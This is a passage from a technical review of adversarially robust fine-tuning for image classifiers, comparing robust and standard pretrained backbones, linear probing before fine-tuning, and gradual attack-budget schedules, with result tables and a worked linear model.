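| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

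Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, as expected, but so did many others. The bound on the loss was even looser. The actual increase in loss, divided by $C_1$ and the size of the head, was 12 to 55 times smaller than the sensitivity score.

The ImageNet rows show that a robust backbone is not robust on every kind of image. Its sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where an attack of only 1/255 reduced the probe's accuracy to zero. Part of the problem was that Nern and colleagues enlarged the small images to 256 by 256 pixels. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images only to 128 by 128, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%. A robust probe can therefore fail even on a robust backbone if the new images look different enough from those used in pretraining.

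They tested a standard backbone only once, on a toy problem. They pretrained a small network to judge the orientation of simple shapes, then trained new heads to predict each shape's size, orientation and position. Under attacks of size 16/255, the sensitivity score was 23.80 for the standard backbone, 2.29 for the adversarially pretrained one and 29.25 for a network with random weights. Standard pretraining had made the features only slightly more stable than untrained ones. The attack raised the error, relative to the size of the head, by 1.20 to 3.32 on the standard backbone and by at most 0.10 on the robust one.

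For standard image backbones, Hua and colleagues' results are better evidence than these theorems, because they trained linear heads adversarially and still got near-zero robust accuracy. But this result depends on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, a quarter of Hua and colleagues' budget, Trivedi and colleagues' 2023 probes on standard backbones kept about 20% robust accuracy on two of three datasets, without any adversarial training.

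### How far TWINS and AutoLoRa support the claim

Two other robust fine-tuning methods start from robust backbones, and both papers compare them with a standard one. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) call robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". They adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of a ResNet-50 at 8/255 from three starting points. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10, in percent.

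| Starting weights | Caltech256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
| Standard backbone | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Robust backbone | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

The robust backbone was 6 to 9 points more accurate under attack on all three datasets. But "indispensable" is too strong, because the standard backbone reached 67% to 82% of the robust backbone's accuracy under attack. It also beat random weights by 8 to 16 points, even though the random-weight models trained for twice as many epochs. Standard pretraining therefore helped robustness, although its features were not robust to begin with.

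Liu and colleagues also froze the robust ResNet-50's weights and adversarially trained only the head, while the normalisation statistics, the running averages used to rescale features, kept updating. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 36.17% on Caltech256 but only 12.46% on CIFAR-10, another case where a robust backbone did not give a very robust probe.

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2024), in *AutoLoRa*, make the weaker claim that larger pretraining budgets are "beneficial" to the fine-tuned model. They varied the budget from 0, which gives a standard backbone, to 8/255. Neither paper includes an experiment with a probed head on a standard backbone.

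### The reply from 40 backbones

The broadest evidence against the necessity claim comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of 40 backbones. They adapted each backbone to six small datasets: Caltech101, FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Cars, flowers, pets and satellite photographs of land use. For each, they used two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, and three training procedures: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and training only the head for 50 epochs. All training attacks used a budget of 4/255.

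They tested every model on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack with three distance measures. They added the 30 accuracies into a single score, which divided by 30 gives an average accuracy. This average is not robust accuracy, because two of the five conditions involve no attack. A model with perfect accuracy on clean and corrupted images but zero accuracy under attack would still average 40%.

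The table gives the best average accuracy, in percent, for each kind of pretraining. The first two rows are both standard backbones.

| Pretraining | Full, 50 epochs | Full, 5 epochs | Head only, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, images only | 66.0 (ConvNeXt-B) | 24.2 (Swin-B) | 27.0 (EVA02-B) |
| Standard, images and captions | 64.7 (ConvNeXt-B) | 18.6 (ConvNeXt-B) | 25.1 (ConvNeXt-B) |
| Robust | 55.4 (ConvNeXt-B) | 25.8 (ConvNeXt-T) | 30.4 (DeiT-S) |

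With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best standard backbone beat the best robust one by more than 10 points. The standard backbone was a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k. Its average of 66.0% shows that it resisted attacks, because even if it had classified every clean and corrupted image correctly, it would have needed an average of at least 43% under the three attacks. A robust backbone is therefore not necessary for a robust model, at least with this much fine-tuning.

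Hua and colleagues' weak results with CLIP may have had more to do with the architecture than with the captions. In the benchmark, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on captioned images ranked second by average accuracy among all 80 combinations of backbone and loss, while a CLIP ViT-B reached only 42.8% at best.

### Comparing like with like

The best standard backbone also had the advantage of being pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the ImageNet-1k dataset used for all five robust backbones. The benchmark includes standard versions of those five architectures pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which make a fairer comparison. Each cell below gives average accuracy in percent for the standard backbone, then the robust one, averaged over the two losses.

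| Architecture | Full, 50 epochs | Full, 5 epochs | Head only, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 51.4 / 50.7 | 16.1 / 7.2 | 14.1 / 10.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 49.7 / 42.2 | 10.8 / 23.0 | 10.7 / 23.4 |
| DeiT-S | 25.4 / 40.6 | 15.5 / 8.4 | 7.8 / 26.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 27.9 / 36.0 | 8.0 / 18.2 | 10.9 / 18.6 |
| ViT-B | 39.7 / 28.4 | 11.5 / 7.1 | 12.2 / 5.3 |
| Average | 38.8 / 39.6 | 12.4 / 12.8 | 11.1 / 16.9 |

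After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, standard and adversarial pretraining performed almost equally well on average, though they differed by up to 15 points on individual architectures. The overall lead of standard backbones therefore seems to come from the wider choice of models and larger pretraining datasets, rather than from standard pretraining itself. This lead is still useful in practice because it doesn't require adversarial pretraining.

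*A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls robust pretraining the clear winner when fine-tuning resources are limited. The averages support this when only the head is trained, but barely do for 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, where the backbone with standard pretraining did better in three of the five pairs. The stronger claim comes from the benchmark's rankings, where robust backbones took the first four places after 5 epochs and the first eight when only the head was trained. Those rankings use a Borda score, which ranks the models separately on each dataset and test condition and adds up the points.

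When most models have almost no accuracy left under attack, this method can give a high rank to a model that has learned very little. With only the head training, a standard EfficientNet-B0 took ninth and tenth place with average accuracies of 3.3% and 1.8%. Guessing would average about 1.8% on these datasets. A model that gives every image the same label keeps its chance-level accuracy under attack, so it outranks models that fall to zero. EfficientNet-B0's high rank suggests that most other probes on standard backbones had close to no robustness, even at 4/255. In that respect the benchmark agrees with Hua and colleagues.

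The two studies' results differ more for full fine-tuning, where the benchmark's settings were more favourable to standard backbones. Its attack budget was half as large, and Heuillet and colleagues tuned separate learning rates for the head and the backbone. A new head can then learn quickly while the backbone changes slowly, which may provide some of the protection that probing first is meant to give.

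### A failed probe could still be a useful start

The evidence supports the claim that a robust probe alone fails on a standard backbone, at least at the usual budgets. A probed head could still be a useful starting point there, because the probe's robust accuracy is measured with the backbone frozen, and the second stage of the recipe changes the backbone. End-to-end fine-tuning raised the standard ViT-B's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from near zero to 50.45%, so the features can become robust when they are trained.

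In some of Nern and colleagues' results, a probe with no robustness was a good starting point. They compared standard probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on their two robust backbones, training only on clean images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, at 1/255 for the ImageNet backbone and 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 one.

| Pretraining data | New task | Probe alone | Fine-tuning, random head | LP-FT |
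|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 | 40 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8 | 7.5 | 27.1 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the probe on the ImageNet backbone had 0% robust accuracy, yet fine-tuning from it ended 10 points above fine-tuning from a random head. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, the probe was fairly robust on CIFAR-10, but starting from it did not help. So a probe's robustness was a poor predictor of its value as a starting point. These experiments used robust backbones and clean training, and LP-FT had only half as many epochs of full fine-tuning, so the gains may not carry over to adversarial fine-tuning of a standard backbone.

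There is also a reason to expect a probed head to do worse than a random one on a standard backbone. Ren and colleagues' theory links feature change to the length of the error vector $e_i$ when fine-tuning begins. On a ten-class task, this length is 0.95 for a random head that gives each class a probability of about 10%, and 1.41 for a head that is confident and wrong. A standard probe on a standard backbone classifies most clean images correctly, but a full-strength attack can make it confidently wrong about nearly all of them. Its errors at the first step of adversarial fine-tuning could then be larger than a random head's, and its larger weights would pass a stronger signal back to the backbone. A robust probe should be less confident after training on attacks it could not resist, but it carries less information about the classes.

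Hua and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained robust probes on standard backbones and adversarially fine-tuned the same backbones from random heads, but never started fine-tuning from the probes.

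## The case that full-strength attacks come too early

Adversarially fine-tuning a standard backbone at a constant full budget can keep the model from learning the new task for much of its training. Ngnawé and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found this with six standard backbones on five small datasets, and largely fixed it by training on clean images first and then gradually strengthening the attack. They did not test probing, since all their runs start from a random head. But a few runs switch abruptly from clean images to full-strength attacks, as the two-stage recipe does with a standard probe, and most of those collapsed.

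### Suboptimal transfer and delayed adaptation

Ngnawé and colleagues call it suboptimal transfer when adversarial fine-tuning leaves a backbone with much lower clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning does. They measured this in standard ViT-B and Swin-B models at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Clean accuracy fell by up to 14% at 1/255 and by at least 10% at 4/255. In the worst cases, it ended below 5%.

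Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but here it also delayed learning, which was more surprising. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a perturbation budget of 4/255, clean validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues call this delayed task adaptation. The delay grew with the budget, and its correlation with the severity of suboptimal transfer was above 90%.

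That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The delay and the final accuracy come from the same validation curve, so a model that never passes 5% has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. A larger budget could also cause the delay and the low accuracy independently. The runs that varied the timing of the attack are better evidence that timing matters.

Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the attack distorts features the task needs, and that near a standard backbone the clean and adversarial losses pull the weights in different directions. With Swin-B on Cars, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss. Under a constant attack, neither loss fell much for the first 20 epochs, and the two stayed nearly equal. This could happen if the model gave every image almost the same scores, which would make it immune to attack but useless as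 a classifier. The evidence for distortion is indirect because it comes from accuracy and loss curves rather than measurements of the features.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues also report in *LORE* that adversarial fine-tuning of image encoders is often unstable early on and ends with worse performance on clean images.

### Raising the budget gradually

The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes only the attack budget. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the target budget and $t$ is the epoch, the budget used in training is

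$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2 .\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. The model therefore trains on clean images for 12 epochs, against a gradually strengthening attack for the next 25, and against the full-strength attack for the last 13. For a target of 4/255, the budget rises by only 0.16/255 per epoch during the middle phase.

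They took both numbers from Swin-B on Aircraft, the worst case of suboptimal transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and under a constant attack the average delay was around 37 epochs. They then used the same schedule for every backbone and dataset. By the rough count used earlier for PGD-7, replacing 12 of the 50 adversarial epochs with clean ones also cuts total computation by about a fifth.

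Researchers had already used gradual attacks in adversarial training from scratch. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, earlier studies in that setting found that increasing attack strength linearly helped vision transformers but did little for residual networks such as ResNet-50.

### Expected robustness

To compare models that trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

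$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon .$$

In practice they measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at $i/255$, expected robustness at 4/255 is $(a_0+2a_1+2a_2+2a_3+a_4)/8$.

Averaging accuracy over attack strengths suits a setting in which attacks vary evenly in strength, but it overstates robustness against an attacker who always uses the full budget. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% on clean images to 20% at the full budget scores 50%, the same as a model with 50% accuracy throughout, although the second model is 30 points more accurate under the strongest attack. The schedule mainly raises clean accuracy, so the metric favours it, and robust accuracy needs to be checked separately.

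### Results on standard backbones

The six backbones were ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50, all with supervised pretraining, and CLIP versions of ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. The table averages over all six. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under APGD with 10 rounds, both in percent. Training and testing used the same budget.

| Dataset | 4/255, constant | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, constant | 8/255, scheduled |
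|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.37 / 3.47 | 69.23 / 29.82 | 2.58 / 1.77 | 64.83 / 20.52 |
| Caltech256 | 65.42 / 43.00 | 81.02 / 48.93 | 50.37 / 25.67 | 75.48 / 33.55 |
| Cars | 25.73 / 14.22 | 82.43 / 45.33 | 4.65 / 2.50 | 77.25 / 28.45 |
| CUB-200 | 47.24 / 23.56 | 77.39 / 34.60 | 19.45 / 5.26 | 70.16 / 17.44 |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.00 / 18.82 | 70.82 / 21.50 | 19.95 / 5.66 | 59.02 / 8.59 |

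Across the five datasets, the schedule raised average clean accuracy from 38% to 76% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and from 19% to 69% at 8/255. Average robust accuracy rose from 21% to 36% at 4/255 and from 8% to 22% at 8/255. Clean accuracy and expected robustness improved at both budgets in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset.

The gains vary widely around the averages. For Swin-B on Cars at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 60.20% to 84.70% and robust accuracy from 29.70% to 43.20%. For the CLIP ConvNeXt-B on the same task, clean accuracy rose from 2.80% to 90.90% and robust accuracy from 1.60% to 74.10%. On Imagenette, an easy set of ten ImageNet classes, Swin-B already reached 97.15% clean accuracy with a constant attack, and the schedule raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by only 0.4 points.

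Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack in four cases, Swin-B on Aircraft and Cars at both budgets, and the scheduled models scored only 0.6 to 1.2 points lower than under APGD. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, gradient attacks had overstated the robustness of frozen robust backbones by 10 points or more. The schedule's gains do not seem to be overstated in this way, at least for Swin-B.

### When the schedule lowers robust accuracy

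At 4/255, the schedule lowered robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 cases, by up to 5.3 points. Four were on Dogs, three on Caltech256 and two on CUB-200. In all nine, the model trained with the constant attack already had more than 56% clean accuracy.

Only 13 of the 30 constant-attack runs reached that level, and the schedule made most of those 13 less robust. It raised robust accuracy in all of the other 17, where transfer had gone badly. The schedule seems to rescue runs that would otherwise fail, and to shift the balance towards clean accuracy in runs that would have worked anyway.

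At 8/255, where most constant-attack runs failed, robust accuracy fell in only three cases: Swin-B on Dogs, and ResNet-50 on Caltech256 and Dogs. The paper's text reports 28 improvements out of 30, but its results show 27.

### Does the order of the attacks matter?

A scheduled model also faces weaker attacks on average, which could explain its better clean accuracy regardless of timing. Another experiment by Ngnawé and colleagues helps separate the effects of attack strength and timing. They drew a new attack budget at random for each epoch, between zero and the target. The random budgets average 50% of the target and the schedule's budgets average 51%, so the two methods differ mainly in the order of the attacks. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent at 4/255.

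| Backbone and dataset | Constant | Random each epoch | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 79.97 / 57.16 | 83.45 / 55.49 | 85.43 / 56.39 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.47 / 40.02 | 74.95 / 34.68 | 76.55 / 34.74 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, Caltech256 | 61.76 / 42.13 | 72.25 / 47.07 | 81.19 / 52.68 |
| Swin-B, Cars | 60.20 / 29.70 | 70.90 / 35.30 | 84.70 / 43.20 |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 4.20 / 2.90 | 43.10 / 8.90 | 70.00 / 19.30 |
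| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, Cars | 2.80 / 1.60 | 8.10 / 3.90 | 90.90 / 74.10 |

On Caltech256, weaker attacks in any order gave Swin-B and ResNet-50 most of the improvement in clean accuracy. On Cars, order mattered a great deal. The CLIP ConvNeXt-B barely learned the task with random budgets, which make a strong attack likely in the first few epochs. The Cars result is the paper's best evidence for the timing account.

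### Robust backbones need the schedule less

Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the comparison on four robust backbones, and a constant attack caused no such failures. On Aircraft at 4/255, the robust backbones had 63% to 78% clean accuracy after fine-tuning with a constant attack, compared with 6% to 8% for their four standard counterparts. The table shows robust accuracy on Cars at 4/255, in percent.

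| Architecture | Standard, constant | Standard, scheduled | Robust, constant | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.90 | 19.10 | 49.30 | 43.40 |
| Swin-B | 29.70 | 43.20 | 60.10 | 54.20 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 43.20 | 57.70 | 68.40 | 63.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.90 | 19.30 | 45.80 | 44.20 |

The schedule raised robust accuracy on every standard backbone and lowered it on every robust one. Even with the schedule, the standard backbones ended 11 to 30 points behind in robust accuracy compared with the robust ones trained at a constant budget. They had caught up in clean accuracy, with 84.70% for the standard Swin-B and 83.10% for the robust one. These results partly support the view that the backbone should already be robust.

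These results do not show that the pretrained backbone must be robust. With the schedule, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B, a standard backbone, had 74.10% robust accuracy on Cars, higher than any of the robust backbones. The schedule also helped the CLIP ViT-B. Hua and colleagues reached only 5.29% robust accuracy with a CLIP ViT-B on Caltech256 at 8/255. On the same data split, Ngnawé and colleagues got a similar 7.29% with a constant attack but 33.70% with the schedule, although the two groups' CLIP weights may differ.

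A robust backbone can fail in a similar way if the attack is strong enough. Zhao and Bagchi fully fine-tuned a robust Swin-B on Caltech256 at budgets up to 24/255. At 24/255, training did not converge to a good solution with either PGD or a one-step attack. Robust pretraining may therefore let a model tolerate stronger attacks from the start, but only up to a limit.

### How well tuned was the constant-budget baseline?

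The size of the schedule's advantage depends on the baseline, and other groups have done much better with a constant attack. Three of the same datasets appear in Liu and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which used a standard ResNet-50 at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Liu and colleagues, constant | Ngnawé and colleagues, constant | Ngnawé and colleagues, scheduled |
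|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.59 / 26.78 | 67.56 / 23.01 |
| CUB-200 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 30.89 / 8.27 | 59.49 / 8.68 |
| Stanford Dogs | 41.99 / 13.32 | 27.14 / 6.95 | 50.89 / 6.92 |

Liu and colleagues' models, trained without a schedule, had about twice the robust accuracy of the scheduled ones. The comparison is rough because the training settings differ and the pretrained weights may too. But it suggests that some of the suboptimal transfer, at least for ResNet-50, comes from the training settings rather than from early attacks.

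Ngnawé and colleagues allowed only 30 minutes per configuration to search for a learning rate and weight decay, while a single full run took roughly 15 minutes to an hour. Their search method also stops unpromising runs early, which works poorly when adaptation is delayed. At epoch 5, a run that will start learning at epoch 25 looks the same as one that never will.

They searched for settings using only the constant attack, then reused the chosen values for the schedule. The comparison may therefore understate the schedule's benefit, since the schedule might do better with its own settings. However, the search may still have missed good settings for the constant attack.

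*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which shares several authors with this work, gives another reason for caution. Its best model, a standard ConvNeXt-B, was trained at a constant attack strength of 4/255 and averaged 66.0% over six datasets, including Aircraft and Cars. If it had done as badly on Aircraft as the ConvNeXt-B of Ngnawé and colleagues, it would have needed to average about 78% on the other five datasets, including its accuracy under attack, which is unlikely.

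Two differences may explain its success: the benchmark's separate learning rates for the head and the backbone, and the TRADES loss, which accounted for eight of the nine top-three places across small, medium and large models. The clean-image term in TRADES gives the model a signal for learning the task from the first step, even under a full-strength attack. Ngnawé and colleagues used only the loss on attacked images. If the choice of loss explains the difference in results, a model needs some way to learn the new classes early, and delaying the attack is one of several.

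### Clean training followed by an abrupt attack

To see which parts of the schedule matter, Ngnawé and colleagues varied $T_1$ and $T_2$ for a standard Swin-B on Cars. Some of these runs are the closest published evidence on what might happen when a standard backbone is suddenly exposed to a full-strength attack after linear probing. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

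| Clean epochs ($T_1$) | Full strength from ($T_2$) | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (constant attack) | 60.20 / 31.90 | 6.50 / 3.20 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.70 / 40.20 | 36.20 / 10.50 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.40 / 44.70 | 63.30 / 21.80 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30 / 40.30 | 75.40 / 19.90 |
| 5 | 5 (abrupt) | 64.20 / 29.50 | 4.20 / 2.40 |
| 5 | 12 | 78.40 / 48.20 | 68.00 / 24.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10 / 48.60 | 74.80 / 26.00 |
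| 12 | 12 (abrupt) | 1.90 / 1.40 | 1.30 / 1.30 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.00 / 47.30 | 78.10 / 26.60 |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.70 / 43.20 | 78.00 / 23.50 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.80 / 35.80 | 81.10 / 16.60 |
| 25 | 25 (abrupt) | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| 25 | 37 | 84.00 / 39.50 | 78.40 / 21.00 |

Some of the constant-attack figures in this table differ from the paper's main results. At 4/255, robust accuracy is 31.90% here but 29.70% in the main results. At 8/255, the main results give 13.20% clean and 5.60% robust accuracy, about twice the figures here. The paper does not explain the difference. The baseline is far behind the schedule in both versions, but the gap at 8/255 is a reason not to read much into any single failed run. The Cars test set also has only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

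The model trained on clean images for twelve epochs, then switched immediately to attacks at 4/255, and ended with 1.90% clean accuracy. Validation accuracy dropped to about its starting level at the switch and never recovered. The head was no longer random by then, and ordinary fine-tuning adapts to this kind of task within about twelve epochs, so a head that fits clean images well was not enough to protect the model.

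Switching after five epochs did less harm but hardly helped. At 4/255, clean accuracy was 4 points higher than with a constant attack, but robust accuracy was 2.4 points lower. At 8/255, both were slightly lower. Switching after 25 epochs was as bad as switching after 12. More clean training before an abrupt attack made the outcome worse here, whereas the outcome should have improved if large errors on clean images were the main danger. This fits the finding that clean fine-tuning raises the adversarial loss, since a model that has become confident on clean images can be confidently wrong on attacked ones.

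Increasing the attack strength gradually gave much higher accuracy than switching abruptly to full strength. After five clean epochs, a seven-epoch ramp gave 78.40% clean and 48.20% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 64.20% and 29.50% for the abrupt switch. At 8/255, the ramp raised clean accuracy from 4.20% to 68.00%.

The clean stage also helped, as long as a ramp followed it. Of the two runs that ramped up to full strength by epoch 12, the one with five clean epochs beat the one with none by 10.7 points in clean accuracy and 8.0 in robust accuracy, even though its ramp was steeper. But the clean stage was not essential, since a slow ramp over all 50 epochs reached 82.30% clean accuracy from a random head. A random head is evidently not a serious obstacle if the early attacks are weak enough.

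A schedule with five clean epochs and full-strength attacks from epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy at 4/255 than the default schedule, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy. A model also needs time to train at full strength, and runs that reached it only at epoch 50 were less robust.

### Why a probe might behave differently

A standard probe followed by full-strength attacks would presumably do badly on a standard backbone, because the change from clean to attacked images is as sudden as in the runs with an abrupt switch. A robust probe might soften that change, but it doesn't become robust on standard features. However, the runs with an abrupt switch differ from the two-stage recipe in several ways.

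The most important difference is that the clean stage updated all the weights. Linear probing leaves the pretrained backbone unchanged, whereas twelve epochs of clean fine-tuning from a random head may already have distorted its features or made them more sensitive to attack. If so, a probed model would be in less danger than the collapse suggests. But the fine-tuned backbone had also adapted to Cars. A probed backbone has not, so it would have to learn the details of the task while under attack, which could leave it worse off.

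The learning rate may also have been too high for a model that had already learned the classes. Ngnawé and colleagues chose it for training from a random head under a constant attack. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned robust backbones from a probed head, they chose rates a fifth or a tenth of those for a random head. A lower rate might have prevented the collapse, but no run tested this.

Switching abruptly to a strong attack mid-run can also cause problems. Ngnawé and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Gradients are usually small after a long clean stage, so when a strong attack makes them large, the first updates can be several times bigger than normal. Longer clean training would make this worse, which matches the pattern in the results. The two-stage recipe might avoid the problem entirely, because it would normally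 start its second stage with a fresh optimiser and a new warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value.

No published work appears to have trained a linear probe on a standard backbone and then fine-tuned the model under either a constant attack or a gradual one. Running both experiments would settle much of this. The constant attack would test whether the collapse extends to probed models. The gradual attack would test whether probing adds anything once the attack no longer comes too early, which is unknown because every scheduled run so far has begun by fine-tuning the whole network from a random head. The closest work from 2026, by Xing and colleagues, changes the training objective for CLIP and keeps the budget at 1/255, so it does not separate the effect of the head from the timing of the attack.

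## How much feature change comes from the head and how much from the attack

The three explanations differ on why a standard backbone's features change during adversarial fine-tuning. If errors from a random head cause most of the change, linear probing should prevent most of it. If the attack causes it, the features have to change whichever head the model starts with, because standard features are not robust. Adding an attack to the linear model of feature distortion helps separate the two causes. It also shows that a head fitted to clean images may not protect the backbone.

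### The linear model with an attack

As before, the backbone is a matrix $B$ and the head is a list of weights $v$, but the label $y$ is now either $+1$ or $-1$. The model is correct when the margin $y\,v^\top Bx$ is positive. An attack can change each number in the input by up to $\varepsilon$, and the worst attack moves every number against the correct answer. The margin then becomes

$$m = y\,v^\top Bx-\varepsilon\|B^\top v\|_1 ,$$

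where $\|B^\top v\|_1$ adds up the absolute weights that the whole model gives to its inputs. With the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the gradient for the backbone is

$$\nabla_B L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\Big(y\,v\,x^\top-\varepsilon\,v\,\mathrm{sign}(B^\top v)^\top\Big).$$

The expression in large brackets is the gradient of the margin. The fraction in front takes the place of the error $r_i$ in the earlier model. The fraction is close to 0 when the attacked margin is large and positive, and close to 1 when it is large and negative.

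A standard probe makes the clean margin large, which would keep the fraction small without an attack. But probing on clean images doesn't limit $\varepsilon\|B^\top v\|_1$. Where this term exceeds the clean margin, the loss stays large and fine-tuning changes the backbone from the first step. Scaling up the head's weights doesn't help, because it multiplies both terms by the same factor and makes the wrong predictions more confident.

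The term with $\mathrm{sign}(B^\top v)$ usually points partly outside the span of the training examples. Features that clean training leaves fixed can therefore change too, and the proof by Kumar and colleagues does not apply to adversarial fine-tuning.

### An illustration with one strong input and 100 weak ones

Suppose an image has one strong input of size 1 and 100 weak inputs of size 0.05, all with the same sign as the label. The backbone adds them into a single feature, each with a weight of 1. With a head weight of 1, the clean margin is $1+100\times0.05=6$.

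Now let $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attack lowers the strong input from 1 to 0.9 and each weak input from 0.05 to −0.05. The attacked margin is $0.9-5=-4.1$, so the model misclassifies every attacked image. The logistic loss is 0.0025 on clean images and 4.12 on attacked ones.

A robust probe cannot fix this. A positive head $v$ gives an attacked margin of $-4.1v$, and a negative head does worse. The best head is therefore zero, which gives every image the same score.

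Changing the backbone can make the attacked margin positive. If the strong input has weight $a$ and each weak input has weight $b$, the attacked margin with a head of 1 is $0.9a-5b$, which is positive only when $a$ is more than about 5.6 times $b$. The head multiplies both weights equally, so it can't change their ratio. Training therefore has to cut the weak inputs' weights relative to the strong one's. Starting from equal weights, the smallest change to $B$ that reaches this ratio has a length of 3.98, about 40% of the length of $B$.

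So a standard backbone needs some feature change to become robust, and not all movement away from the pretrained features is distortion.

The table compares the size of the backbone's gradient at the first step under three heads. It assumes a small random head of 0.1 with the correct sign.

| Starting head | Clean margin | Attacked margin | Gradient, clean training | Gradient, adversarial training |
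|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.41 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
| Standard probe, 1 | 6 | −4.1 | 0.003 | 1.01 |
| Robust probe, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In clean training, the random head pushes the backbone about 14 times harder than the standard probe does, but under attack the standard probe pushes it about 16 times harder. The exact ratios depend on the size chosen for the random head, but they show how an attack can reverse the usual argument for probing first.

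Here the strong push raises the weight on the strong input and lowers the weights on the weak ones, as robustness requires, so a strong push is not necessarily harmful. On the weak inputs, the clean and adversarial gradients point in opposite directions, which is consistent with the conflict between the two losses that Ngnawé and colleagues describe near a standard backbone.

### The head can fail before the features adapt

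The outcome in this example is worse if the head and backbone train together. When the head starts from a standard probe of 1, with very small steps and a full-strength attack throughout, training shrinks it, because a smaller head makes the attacked margin less negative. By the time the head reaches zero, the strong input's weight has risen only from 1 to 1.11, and the weak inputs' weights have fallen from 1 to 0.99. The backbone's gradient is then also zero, so training stops.

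A small random head reaches zero even sooner, and the robust probe starts at zero. Only a head larger than about 3.98 would stay nonzero long enough for the features to become robust. A standard probe that large would have a clean margin of about 24 and a loss below 10⁻¹⁰, far past the point where anyone would normally stop probing.

In this case the model fails although its features have barely changed, so low accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning does not prove that the features were distorted. When the head is zero, the clean and adversarial losses are also equal, as they nearly were early in the constant-attack run with Swin-B on Cars.

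Strengthening the attack gradually avoids the failure. The standard probe's margin stays positive until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.059. If $\varepsilon$ rises slowly enough to keep the margin positive, the head keeps growing and the strong input gains weight relative to the weak ones. This also works from a small random head, because the model can learn the task before the attack becomes strong.

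The loss function matters as well. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives the TRADES loss for an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ as

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

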